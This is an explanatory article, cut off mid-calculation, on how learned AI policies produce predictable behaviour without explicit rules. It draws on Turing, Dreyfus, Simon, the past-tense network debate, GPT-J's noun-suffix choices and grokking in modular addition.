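# Predictable behaviour in learned AI policies without explicit rules

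## What a learned policy is, and what it means to predict one

In machine learning, a policy is the mapping from what a system observes to what it does. A chess program's policy takes a board position and yields a move, and a chatbot's policy takes the conversation so far and yields the next piece of text. Programmers can write a policy by hand as a list of instructions, or they can use a training procedure to produce one from examples or trial and error, which is called a learned policy. Most AI systems in wide use now run on learned policies, and their behaviour is mostly steady enough for people to rely on, even though nobody wrote instructions for it.

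A hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate the main terms. Its policy takes in a camera image and a battery reading and outputs speeds for two wheels. The policy computes these speeds with a neural network, a program that passes the input through layers of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The manufacturer trains the network in a simulator with thousands of simulated flats. The weights start at random values, so the robot moves erratically at first. Whenever it reaches its charger before the battery runs out, the training program adjusts the weights to make the actions that led there more likely. After enough rounds, the robot drives to the charger nearly every time. A number called the random seed determines the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the flats. The manufacturer may later fine-tune the policy, which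 means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of data, such as scans of one customer's house.

The training distribution is the range of situations the robot meets in training and how often each occurs. For example, 60 percent of the simulated flats might have wooden floors and 40 percent carpet, and the charger might always stand under a window. Distribution shift is any difference between this distribution and the one the robot meets in use. If most customers have carpet, the shift is mild, since each home still resembles something in the simulator. A charger in a windowless cupboard is out of distribution because the simulator never produced one.

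Success in training does not determine what the robot will do about the cupboard, because two different policies would have earned the same score. One steers by the look of the charger and the other by the bright window. The window is a shortcut, a feature that gives the right answer in training but stops doing so elsewhere. A robot that drives around the chairs in a new house and parks under the window, with the charger two rooms away, shows goal misgeneralisation, which means that it competently pursues, in a new situation, a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method arrive at one of the many behaviours that fit the training data equally well.

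### Rules, laws and Turing's unpredictable program

A robot that always returns to its charger shows a regularity, which is a stable pattern in behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it. An explicit rule is something narrower, a stated instruction that the system represents and that helps cause its behaviour. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Understanding "Rules"*, illustrate the difference with planets, whose orbits physical laws describe very well although the planets make no use of those laws. Similarly, one driver may stop at a red light because she knows the traffic regulations, while another, who has never heard of them, stops because he likes the colour. Both behave in accordance with the rule, but only the first driver follows it. No observer could tell them apart on ordinary roads, but one might if the second driver also stopped for a red neon sign outside a shop.

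Hahn and Chater also point out that programmers can rewrite any computation as a set of if-then rules, so the claim that a system has or lacks rules means little without a stated level of description. The robot's network runs on ordinary software, which consists of instructions, but none of those instructions is about chargers or batteries.

The mathematician Alan Turing drew a similar distinction in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He separated "rules of conduct", precepts that a person can be conscious of and act on, from "laws of behaviour", laws of nature as they apply to a body, such as that a man squeaks if you pinch him. He was replying to an old argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything a person should do, such as when a faulty traffic light shows red and green together. That argument shows at most that people lack a complete set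 of rules of conduct. It leaves open whether complete laws of behaviour govern what they do, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which anyone could say they had searched enough and no such laws existed. A learned policy is in much the same position. It need not contain any rule of conduct about chargers, but its weights and arithmetic fix every output, apart from any deliberate use of chance.

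An observer may be unable to predict a system's behaviour even when complete laws determine it. Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the reply to an untried number. He reported no test of this challenge, but one such program would be enough to show that replies can follow from written instructions and still be unpredictable to someone who has seen only a long list of past replies.

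The difficulty comes from how much the observer has worked out. Earlier in the paper Turing described a toy machine, a wheel that clicks through three positions unless a lever stops it, with a lamp that lights in one of them. A small table is enough to predict everything this machine will do. In principle a table could also predict the Manchester computer, but that machine had about 2 to the power 165,000 possible states. Turing admitted that in practice machines surprised him "with great frequency", largely because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to the fallacy that a person who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once.

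In the last pages of the paper, Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through reward and punishment. He expected that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", yet able to some extent to predict what the pupil would do. He thought this would apply most strongly to the later education of a machine that had grown from a well-tried design. He contrasted it with ordinary computing, where the programmer aims to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. So the paper describes both a machine that follows exact instructions but can't be predicted from outside, and one that can be predicted to some extent by a teacher who knows little about its inside. Turing did not say what the teacher's predictions would be based on, but presumably the teacher would draw on knowledge of the lessons and of earlier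 pupils.

Frank Rosenblatt, who built the perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s, turned this order of work into a research programme. In a passage quoted in Dreyfus and Dreyfus's *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, he argued that it is easier to build the physical system and then investigate how it behaves than to specify the behaviour and design a system to match. Under this approach, researchers find out what a machine will do by studying it after it has been built.

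### Order without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave a chapter of *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) the subtitle "Orderly Behavior Without Recourse to Rules". He and Stuart Dreyfus later illustrated the idea with chess in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992). They describe a beginner who applies rules about material and control of the centre, and a master for whom "the right move just pops into his head". They see no reason to suppose that the master uses the beginner's rules or any others. *Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) went further, arguing that learning and skilful action need no representations in the mind or brain. The chess example is weak evidence that masters play without rules, because a master who is aware of no rule may still have a tacit one, which Hahn and Chater's definition expressly covers. According to *Hubert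 Dreyfus on practical intelligence*, the philosopher John McDowell opposed Dreyfus on different grounds, holding that rationality permeates perception and action.

If no rule produces the order in a policy's behaviour, some of it may come from the environment. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter from his book on artificial systems, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, described an ant crossing a beach, angling up a steep dunelet and detouring around a pebble. The ant's path looks irregular on paper and is hard to describe, but its complexity comes from the surface of the beach, and another small creature with the same home might well take a similar path. Simon offered this as an empirical hypothesis, which could be tested by giving an artificial ant a few simple abilities and comparing its behaviour with the real ant's. He extended the hypothesis to human thinking, and preferred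 to count the contents of memory as part of the environment.

*The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996) argues that artificial systems are as they are because goals or purposes mould them to the environment in which they live. A learned policy's environment shapes its weights during training and its behaviour at every moment of use. Someone who knows the environment can therefore predict much of what the policy will do without examining its internal structure. That advantage shrinks when the environment changes, and the policy's internal structure then matters more.

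### Regular, correct and predictable

People who call a machine reliable often confuse three properties. Behaviour is regular when it shows a stable pattern, correct when it is what the designers or users intended, and predictable when an observer with stated knowledge can assign accurate probabilities to it in advance. A robot that parks under the window in every house is regular, and anyone who knows about the window can predict it, but it is wrong every time in the house with the cupboard. Another robot might always reach its charger, but by a route that varies with small changes in the light. Its arrival is correct and predictable, but its route may be unpredictable to every observer. Turing's Manchester program, assuming it used no random element, was regular because it always gave the same reply to the same number, and correct because it did exactly what its author had written, but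 an outsider would fail to predict its replies.

How predictable a policy is therefore depends on who is predicting it. A customer who has watched the robot for a month knows its past behaviour in one home. An engineer with access to the simulator knows more. She can see that every charger stood under a window and suspect a shortcut, but she cannot tell from the simulator alone whether the robot uses it. Someone with a copy of the weights is in the strongest position, because they can feed in a picture of the new house and read off the wheel speeds. But they need an accurate picture of the situation before it arises.

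Researchers can also look inside the network for a world model, information from which they can recover the environment's states and the transitions between them. For the robot, this would be something like a floor plan. If the plan is accurate and the robot steers by it, a researcher could predict what detour the robot will take if somebody shuts a door.

Forecasts also need a score. Suppose the robot reaches its charger in 95 homes out of 100. A forecaster who always predicts success is right in 95 cases without showing any insight. The share of correct forecasts is therefore meaningful only when compared with a baseline, usually the score from always predicting the most common outcome. A forecaster who correctly predicts three of the five failures and raises no false alarms gets 98 right, which is only three points above the baseline but more than half of the five-point improvement that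 was possible.

For forecasts that come as probabilities, a standard measure is the Brier score. Write 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, take the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, and average over all forecasts. Lower is better. Two forecasts of 90 percent, one of which comes true, give:

- robot arrives: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- robot fails: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

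The average is 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50 percent both times. In the hundred homes, predicting 95 percent for every home scores 0.0475, so a forecaster who claims to know something about the robot has to score lower than that.

Some policies choose actions partly at random, and their behaviour can be predictable without being certain. If a random draw makes a policy take an action 30 percent of the time, the best forecast anyone can make without seeing the draw is 0.3, which has an expected Brier score of 0.21.

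### Why a policy needs a measure of similarity

Two camera images are almost never identical, so strictly speaking, nearly every situation the robot meets is new. A policy is useful only if it treats some new situations like old ones. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study this with a model small enough to calculate by hand. Their agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, and humans reward one choice or the other. In their running example, someone asks an assistant to share a document, and the assistant can send it or withhold it.

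The simplest learned policy in the model keeps a separate tally for each situation. If a situation has come up *n* times, and humans rewarded sending in *k* of them, the policy next sends with probability

(α + k) / (α + β + n)

where α and β are positive numbers, fixed before any experience, that work like a few imaginary earlier observations. With α = β = 1, ten requests of one sort and no reward for sending bring the probability down to 1/12, or about 0.08. In a situation that has never come up, *k* and *n* are both zero, and the policy falls back on its starting assumption, α/(α + β), here one half. However much it has learnt about neighbouring situations, none of it carries over. (An observer who knows α and β can forecast this exactly, which is one more case of predictable behaviour that need not be correct.)

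An averaging policy does carry experience across. Its probability of sending is a weighted average of the starting assumption and the reward frequencies in all the situations met so far, and the weights can depend on how similar each of these is to the present one. Suppose that the assistant has met confidential documents at three levels of urgency, and humans never rewarded sending them. It has also met very urgent requests for harmless documents, where humans rewarded sending nine times in ten. Now somebody wants a confidential document more urgently than anyone has before. Give the starting assumption a weight of 1, each of the three confidential cases a weight of 3, and the harmless case no weight:

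(1 × 0.5 + 9 × 0 + 0 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.05

The assistant almost always withholds. Next, keep the history and let urgency count as the likeness that matters, with a weight of 1 for each confidential case and 6 for the urgent harmless one:

(1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0 + 6 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.59

Now it sends more often than not. Brennan and colleagues state in Proposition 5 that, for any choice of weights, the answer stays within the range spanned by the starting assumption and the frequencies already met, and that situations with the same weights receive the same answer. Here the range runs from 0 to 0.9. The bound is weak because, as they note, it rules out very little once the policy has met situations in which humans nearly always reward the task. The answer then depends on where the weight falls.

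Nobody can read a list of weights of this sort from a neural network. Brennan and colleagues therefore trained small networks in a simulated version of the same choice. They then tested them in situations where humans never reward completing the task, with the task's value set as high as 6, twice the highest value in training. Networks that had learnt to predict which choice humans would reward behaved much like an averaging policy, with a low probability of completing the task inside the trained range and a probability of only 0.08 or 0.09 at a value of 6. Other networks had learnt to repeat whichever of their own actions had earned a reward. These never broke the rule inside the trained range, but at a value of 6 they broke it with probability 0.69 or 0.83, depending on how much past experience they went on training with. An evaluator who tested only the trained range would have picked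 the wrong networks. Adding an input that marked the situations where the rule applied, an obvious remedy, made one of the better networks worse, raising its probability of breaking the rule from 0.08 to 0.43. These results are averages over five random seeds for very small networks, and Brennan and colleagues do not claim that the same mechanisms govern deployed language models.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus asked in 1992 which similarity a network should generalise by. A network should give the same output to further inputs "of the same type", but the designer has one definition of the type in mind, and when the output is a surprise, one could equally well say that the network was using another definition. They illustrate this with a legend about the army and an early network that learned to tell photographs of woods with tanks from photographs of woods without them. The network passed a test on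 photographs held back from training but failed completely on a new batch, because the tanks in the first batch had all been photographed on a sunny day. Dreyfus and Dreyfus concluded that a network must share the size, architecture and even the socialisation of a human brain to share people's sense of a proper generalisation. An anecdote is too little evidence for that conclusion. Their narrower argument is stronger. Tens of thousands of training cases still leave a large network's parameters undetermined, so two networks can agree on all of those cases and differ on the next input.

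A policy may also receive an input unlike anything in training. It may then give a default answer, the single output that would score best in training if the network ignored its input (called the optimal constant solution). If the robot also estimates its distance from the charger, and training penalises the squared error, its default answer is the average distance in the simulated flats. The tally policy's starting assumption looks similar, but the designer sets it before training, whereas the default answer depends on the training data.

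For any particular learned policy, then, there are four things to find out:

1. What was regular in its behaviour under familiar conditions?
2. What produced the regularity? The candidates include structure in the training environment, the inductive bias of the learning method, the chance of a particular run, and an explicit rule that somebody added.
3. What changed in the new conditions?
4. Could anyone have foretold the new behaviour, from what knowledge, and how much better than a baseline?

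It is easy to answer the last of these questions too generously. In the tank legend, the weather explains the classifier's results, but nobody mentioned the weather until the classifier had failed on new photographs.

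## Invented words: from the past-tense network to GPT-J

Linguists often use made-up words to test what a speaker knows about grammar. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko reported that children who accept *rick* as a verb tend to say *ricked* for the past tense. They have never heard *ricked*, so memory alone cannot explain the answer, and Berko took such answers as evidence that children unconsciously know a rule. Children also go through a period of saying *comed* or *camed* after they have used *came* correctly. Many researchers saw these errors as a sign that children had learned the past-tense rule and were applying it too widely.

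Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, disputed that inference. They built a small neural network that turns the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense, and argued that a mechanism can behave lawfully with "no explicit representation of the rule". They compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular cells form when balls of wax press against each other, without any stated rule. They accepted that rules describe people's speech fairly closely, but rejected the need to assume that speakers store those rules in some hidden form.

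### The 1986 network

The network has 460 input units and 460 output units, each either on or off. Each unit stands for a combination of features in three successive sounds, such as a stop consonant, a vowel and a nasal. *Came* switches on the unit for that combination, because *k* is a stop and *m* is a nasal. Rumelhart and McClelland blurred this code by also switching on most of the units for similar combinations, so that what the network learnt about one verb would carry over to verbs that sound like it. They therefore chose the network's measure of similarity themselves, and based it on sound.

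Every input unit has a weighted connection to every output unit. To decide whether an output unit comes on, the program adds up the weights from all the active input units, which gives the net input, and compares the sum with the unit's threshold θ. The unit comes on with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(net − θ) / T))

where T, the temperature, sets how much chance enters. With a net input of 45, a threshold of 0 and a temperature of 15, the probability is about 0.95. In training, the program compares each output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit is off and should be on, the program raises the weights from all active input units by 1 and lowers the threshold by 1. If the unit is on and should be off, it does the reverse.

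A toy version with eight input and eight output units shows how this procedure produces rule-like behaviour. Each input pattern has one active unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular output keeps the first two and swaps 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. Rumelhart and McClelland made one of the 18 possible patterns, 1-4-7, an exception that stays unchanged. They first trained the network on the exception and one regular pattern, 20 times each, and it got each output unit right close to 90 percent of the time. Then they trained it on all 18. After ten rounds, the network was giving the regular output for the exception it had previously learnt, and after 40 it still got units 7 and 8 wrong for that pattern more than half the time. By 500 rounds, it handled both the exception and the regular patterns nearly perfectly. The learning procedure was the same throughout, so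 the rise and fall of the error came from the mix of examples.

The full network went through a similar sequence. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, presenting each ten times. They then added 410 less common verbs and trained it on all 420 for another 190 rounds. For about 20 rounds after the change, regularised forms such as *gived* were stronger than the correct forms of the common irregular verbs. The correct forms then slowly recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

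The results on new verbs are harder to interpret. The network had been trained on only ten verbs when the 410 verbs first appeared, and it got between 65 and 75 percent of the output features right, compared with 50 percent by chance. Some of what it had learnt therefore carried over, although counting correct features is much more lenient than counting correct words. Rumelhart and McClelland also held back 86 rarer verbs, 72 of them regular, and tested the finished network on these without changing its weights. They argued that it could respond appropriately to verbs it had not been trained on. However, *Are we there yet?* (Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater, 2019) cites two studies from the 1990s in which the network failed to produce regular endings for invented verbs.

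### The reply, and a second attempt with modern networks

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long rebuttal in 1988. They objected to the code of three-sound features, which cannot represent some words properly, and argued that the network could learn patterns that occur in no human language. They also thought it failed at its own task, because it got too many past tenses wrong. Finally, they disputed its resemblance to children. The network started to produce forms like *gived* when the share of regular verbs in its training jumped from 20 to 80 percent all at once, and Pinker and Prince denied that any such jump explains children's errors. Rumelhart and McClelland had admitted that their schedule exaggerated how abrupt the change is, but they pointed out that young children's vocabularies do grow explosively at some point.

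Pinker and Prince instead proposed two routes. Speakers apply an explicit rule to regular verbs and memorise irregular ones, which occasionally serve as models for new verbs (someone who knows *sing* and *ring* may offer *splang* as the past tense of *spling*). McClelland and Patterson, who favour networks, describe the rule as applying uniformly to any verb stem, regardless of its meaning, sound or frequency. A rule this strict makes strong predictions, which later became useful for testing language models.

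The argument lasted for decades. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) reviewed it after 25 years and thought it unclear who had won, although the network's central ideas, especially the attention to statistical structure, had spread through the study of language.

In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell reopened the question with an encoder-decoder network, which reads a verb's sounds in order and then produces the past tense one sound at a time, avoiding the problem with the old code. They reported that the network was nearly perfect on the training verbs and matched people's answers on invented verbs more closely than a rule-based model by Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes did. But the result came from a single trained network. Corkery and colleagues trained 20 networks of the same design with different random seeds, ten on each of two lists of about 4,000 verbs.

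All the networks learnt the training verbs about as well as possible, given that pairs such as *write* and *right* sound the same but have different past tenses. Average accuracy was above 99.5 percent on both lists. The networks differed widely on invented verbs. The rank correlation between a network's probabilities for regular forms and the rates at which people produced those forms ranged from 0.15 to 0.56. The networks nearly always ranked the same past tense first, usually the regular one, but rarely ranked the same one second. Someone who knew the training verbs and a network's score on them could therefore have predicted its most common answer for an invented verb, but little else about its behaviour on such verbs.

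Perhaps each network should count as one speaker, since people differ too. Corkery and colleagues tried this by training 50 networks and pooling 100 sampled answers from each. The correlation was 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular forms. Shorter training did not solve the problem either, because the networks matched people best after ten passes through the verbs, when they got only 6.5 percent of the real irregular verbs right. The rule-based model of Albright and Hayes fitted people's answers best on six of eight measures.

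These experiments test whether a network behaves like a person, not whether it uses rules. A network could be a poor model of people and still work by rules or by comparison with remembered examples. To find out which it uses, researchers have to predict the network's own answers.

### Two ways to make a noun

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, did this with GPT-J, a language model with about six billion weights. The model's training text, the Pile, is public, so they could check that a word was new to the model and train rival models on words from the same text.

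Hofmann and colleagues studied how English turns adjectives into nouns with *-ity* or *-ness*. Adjectives in *-ish* take *-ness* (*selfishness*) and those in *-able* mostly take *-ity* (*availability*), but those in *-ive* and *-ous* vary much more. They used a program to generate 50 invented adjectives for each of these four endings, such as *tegornable*, *friquish*, *cormasive* and *momogorous*. Neither the adjectives nor the nouns made from them occur in the Pile. For each adjective, they computed the probability that GPT-J assigns to the two possible nouns and counted the likelier one as its choice. Because the wording of a prompt can change a language model's output, they repeated this with 12 prompts. Some asked for a noun outright, and others gave little more than the adjective and an arrow.

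They compared these choices with the predictions of two much simpler models. One was Albright and Hayes's rule learner, which starts from pairs of words, finds what sounds they share, and merges the results into more and more general rules. It scores each rule's reliability by how often the rule works among the words it applies to, with a correction for small samples. It then applies the most reliable rule that fits a new word. In the past tense, for example, one rule adds *-ed* to verbs ending in *t* or *d*, as in *needed*, while another turns *ee* into a short *e* between *r* or *l* and *d*, as in *bred*. Both fit the invented verb *gleed*, so the choice between *gleeded* and *gled* depends on which rule is more reliable.

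The exemplar model contains no rules. It stores the words themselves (an exemplar is a stored instance), and compares a new adjective with all of them. It is a version of the Generalized Context Model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed to explain how people sort things they perceive into categories. A standard way to write it is

P(-ness) = S(-ness) / (S(-ness) + S(-ity))

where S(-ness) is the sum, over all stored adjectives *j* that take *-ness*, of

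nⱼ × exp(−dⱼ / c)

and S(-ity) is the same sum for *-ity*. Here dⱼ is the distance in sound between the new adjective and stored adjective *j*, and *c* sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The number nⱼ depends on what the model counts. If it counts word types, every different noun counts once, as in a dictionary. If it counts tokens, a noun that occurs 500 times in the text counts 500 times. The rule learner also comes in both versions.

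Suppose, with *c* = 1, that one stored adjective at distance 1 takes *-ness* and ten at distance 3 take *-ity*. The close one contributes exp(−1), or 0.37, and each distant one contributes 0.05. If each word type counts once, P(-ness) is 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.50), or about 0.42, so *-ity* is more likely. If words are instead weighted by frequency, and the *-ness* noun occurs 1,000 times and each of the others 100 times, P(-ness) rises to about 0.88, making *-ness* more likely with the same stored words.

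### What GPT-J did with the invented adjectives

The table below shows how many different nouns in the Pile have each ending, and what share of GPT-J's choices each model matched.

| Adjective ending | Nouns in *-ity* | Nouns in *-ness* | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 11,081 | 1,034 | .893 | .893 | .893 | .893 |
| *-ish* | 0 | 1,502 | .997 | .997 | .997 | .997 |
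| *-ive* | 4,508 | 2,438 | .658 | .662 | .622 | .688 |
| *-ous* | 1,372 | 2,450 | .657 | .613 | .610 | .703 |

The two regular endings cannot distinguish the accounts, because all four models predicted *-ity* for every adjective in *-able* and *-ness* for every one in *-ish*. GPT-J made 600 choices per ending, one for each of 50 words in each of 12 prompts. For *-ish*, a score of .997 means that it departed from *-ness* twice, with *turgeishity* and *prienishity*. For *-able*, it departed from *-ity* about 64 times, and every model got all of those wrong. Much earlier research on rules in language models has the same problem, because it looked at very regular grammar, such as subject-verb agreement, where an exemplar model and a rule learner make the same predictions.

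For *-ive* and *-ous* the models often disagreed, and the exemplar model that counts tokens came closest to GPT-J on both, by a small margin. On *-ous* it matched .703 of GPT-J's choices against .657 for the better rule learner, a difference of a little over two words in 50, which Hofmann and colleagues mark as statistically significant. On *-ive* the figures are .688 and .662, and they do not mark that gap as significant. The exemplar model that counts types did worse than both rule learners on both suffixes, so the advantage came from combining stored examples with token counts. The token-counting model still missed about three choices in ten, compared with five in ten for random guessing.

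The models disagree on which noun to form from the invented adjective *pepulative*. Both rule learners apply a rule that adds *-ity* to adjectives in *-tive*, since no competing rule is as reliable. The larger neighbourhood of adjectives in *-lative* also favours *-ity*, with 88 nouns in *-ity* and only 27 in *-ness*. Some of the closest neighbours favour *-ness*, though. For example, *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times in the Pile and *manipulativity* 26 times. An exemplar model that counts types counts each of those two nouns once and predicts *-ity*. One that counts tokens predicts *-ness*, partly because *manipulativeness* is so frequent. GPT-J also favours *-ness*.

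The regular endings are easy to forecast. Anyone who knew that the Pile has 1,502 nouns in *-ishness* and none in *-ishity* could have predicted almost everything GPT-J did with *friquish* and similar invented words, without using a model or having access to the weights. The two exceptions are odd because the training text has no nouns in *-ishity*. In their 2024 preprint, *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann and colleagues suggest that they occur because a network of GPT-J's design cannot give zero attention to any part of its input, so the sounds or letters before *-ish* always have some influence, even though they are irrelevant to the ending.

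### Does GPT-J use a rule for the regular endings?

GPT-J might still use Pinker and Prince's two routes, applying a rule for *-ish* and comparing words with examples for *-ive*. Tests with invented adjectives can't rule this out, so Hofmann and colleagues then tested nouns that occur in the Pile and expanded the set of adjective endings from four to ten.

Comparison with examples requires memory, and GPT-J appears to have a lot of it. Across 48,995 adjectives, it gave the higher probability to the noun that was more common in the Pile 89.5 percent of the time. It did so 84 percent of the time even for adjectives in *-ive*, where the ending is a poor guide. That is hard to achieve without information about individual words. However, someone can remember thousands of words and also know a rule, so this result does not show whether GPT-J also uses a rule.

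The decisive test uses McClelland and Patterson's strict idea of a rule. If a rule adds *-ness* to every adjective in *-ish*, speakers have no need to store *selfishness*, and how often they have met the word should make no difference. Hofmann and colleagues took adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile. They measured GPT-J's confidence as the log probability of the noun that occurs minus that of the noun that does not. They then compared its confidence for nouns that occur at most ten times with its confidence for nouns that occur more than 100 times. Under the strict rule, the two groups should not differ.

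GPT-J was more confident about frequent nouns than rare ones for all ten endings and with all 12 prompts. The effect was smallest for endings where nearly all adjectives take the same suffix, and larger where they are split between *-ity* and *-ness*. The entropy of this split accounted for 75 percent of the variation in the size of the effect. An exemplar model would predict this. A rare noun in *-ishness* has only *-ness* neighbours, so seeing the noun itself more often adds little. Frequency matters more for a noun formed from an *-ive* adjective, because its neighbours include both *-ity* and *-ness* nouns. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J handles none of these endings by rule, and that rule-like behaviour is one end of a continuum.

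This is good evidence against the strict rule, but weaker evidence against a mixed system that stores common nouns and also has a rule for unfamiliar adjectives. Such a system would also be more confident about frequent nouns, and the test contains only nouns that GPT-J could have stored. Rules with graded reliability, like those of Albright and Hayes, would also be less decisive for a mixed class, so memory could have more influence. The experiment therefore counts against particular kinds of rule, above all the kind in the two-route theory, but, as Hahn and Chater's argument implies, it cannot exclude every description of GPT-J in terms of rules.

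### Types, tokens and people

People may well compare new words with old ones, as GPT-J appears to, and earlier research had explained the choice between *-ity* and *-ness* in that way. But people differ from GPT-J in what they count. Earlier studies concluded that people extend a pattern according to how many different words follow it, so a very common noun has no more influence than a rare one.

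Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native speakers to choose nouns for the invented adjectives and took the majority answer for each. The exemplar model that counts types matched the most majority answers, 76 percent for *-ive* and 64 percent for *-ous*. The version that counts tokens matched 70 and 52 percent, and GPT-J matched 63 and 50 percent. GPT-4, a much more capable model, matched 44 and 40 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the poor match of both language models to a reliance on token frequency.

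The human answers are an unreliable standard for these two endings. Speakers' agreement with each other was only 0.096 for *-ive* and 0.054 for *-ous*, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Each adjective had 11 judgements, so one person could sometimes reverse the majority. Agreement was much higher for *-ish*, where the language models matched people almost perfectly. The comparison does show that GPT-4 is no closer to people than GPT-J on *-ive* and *-ous*, but little can be concluded from the exact percentages.

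A separate test with real words supports the idea that GPT-J lacks something people have. People find *precancellation* familiar even though it is rare, presumably because they recognise its parts. Hofmann and colleagues used 2,835 rare words that people had rated for familiarity in earlier research. People rated words with recognisable parts as more familiar than words without them, but GPT-J gave the words with parts slightly lower probabilities, in line with their slightly lower average frequency. Over the whole list of 19,320 words, frequency accounted for 37 percent of the variation in people's ratings and 75 percent of that in GPT-J's log probabilities.

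### Beyond GPT-J

The University of Oxford's press release *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’* presented the study as showing that the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT generalise in a "surprisingly human-like way". The experiments support less than that, because most of them tested one model from 2021 on one choice between two endings. In the comparison with people, both language models were less human-like than the simple models on the endings that vary.

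There is little evidence that GPT-4 works by exemplars. Hofmann and colleagues could not obtain its probabilities, so they asked it directly which noun it preferred. Its training text is secret, so they had to compare its answers with those of models trained on the Pile. In the preprint, the exemplar model that counts tokens matched 80 percent of GPT-4's choices on *-ous*, and the corresponding rule learner matched 76 percent, a difference of two words in 50. On *-ive*, the figures were 50 and 48 percent, a difference of one word, and both are about as good as guessing. In each case the versions that count tokens did better than those that count types, which gives some support for the importance of token frequency but very little for exemplars over rules. The word-frequency test, which is the main evidence for exemplars on the regular endings, needs both output probabilities and word counts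 from the training text, so nobody outside OpenAI could have run it on GPT-4 in the same form.

In *Extracting Linguistic Information from Large Language Models*, Temesgen, Di Marco and Fraser (2025) tested how well GPT-4o, a later model, splits derived words into their parts, and ended with "important doubts" about such models' ability to generalise. Trouble with splitting words fits the finding that GPT-J gains nothing from recognisable parts, but a model that compares examples and one that has learnt poor rules could both have this trouble. Even a firm answer about noun endings would not show how a network handles other tasks, since researchers have found an exact procedure inside some small networks trained on arithmetic.

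## Addition: when a network learns an exact procedure

These experiments mostly use modular addition, in which the count returns to 0 when it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. On a clock where 12 counts as 0, 10 + 5 = 3. The clock has 12 positions, so this is addition modulo 12. With a modulus of 113, there are 113 × 113, or 12,769, pairs of numbers to add, few enough for researchers to check every answer a network gives.

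In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers on tables of this kind. Transformers, the design behind GPT-J and most current language models, use a step called attention to move information between positions in the input. The network learnt from a random part of the table and then had to fill in the rest. Each number was given to it as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7, and any regularity it found had to come from the pattern of the table. For such a network, multiplication modulo 97 (leaving out zero) is the same task as addition modulo 96 with the symbols renamed.

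In the best-known run from "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets", a network learnt division modulo 97 from half of the table. It was close to perfect on that half within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to get it right. The paper called this delayed improvement grokking. Anyone who had stopped the run at 10,000 steps could reasonably have concluded that the network had only memorised its examples.

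The delay is longest when the network sees barely enough of the table. With larger shares, accuracy on the two parts rises more or less together. In one table that Power and colleagues studied closely, when the network was training on around 25 to 30 percent of the data, removing another 1 percent lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 percent. For a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised, even with 95 percent of the table. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic, so it depends on the training setup and is not specific to arithmetic.

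### Adding by angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network does after it has generalised. They trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113 on 30 percent of the pairs (about 3,800) and tested it on the rest. In each of five runs with different random seeds, the network soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs.

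From the weights of one such network they recovered this procedure for adding *a* and *b*:

1. Turn each number into a point on a circle. The number *a* becomes the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number *k*, the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. Add the two angles with the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
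3. Give every possible answer *c* the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. Do this at several frequencies, add up the scores, and choose the answer with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. The score therefore peaks at the right answer even when *a* + *b* is larger than 112, so the network needs no separate step to wrap the sum around.

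On the twelve-hour clock with *k* = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 10 sits at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 5 sits at 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The identities give:

- cos(w(a+b)) = (0.5 × −0.87) − (−0.87 × 0.5) = 0
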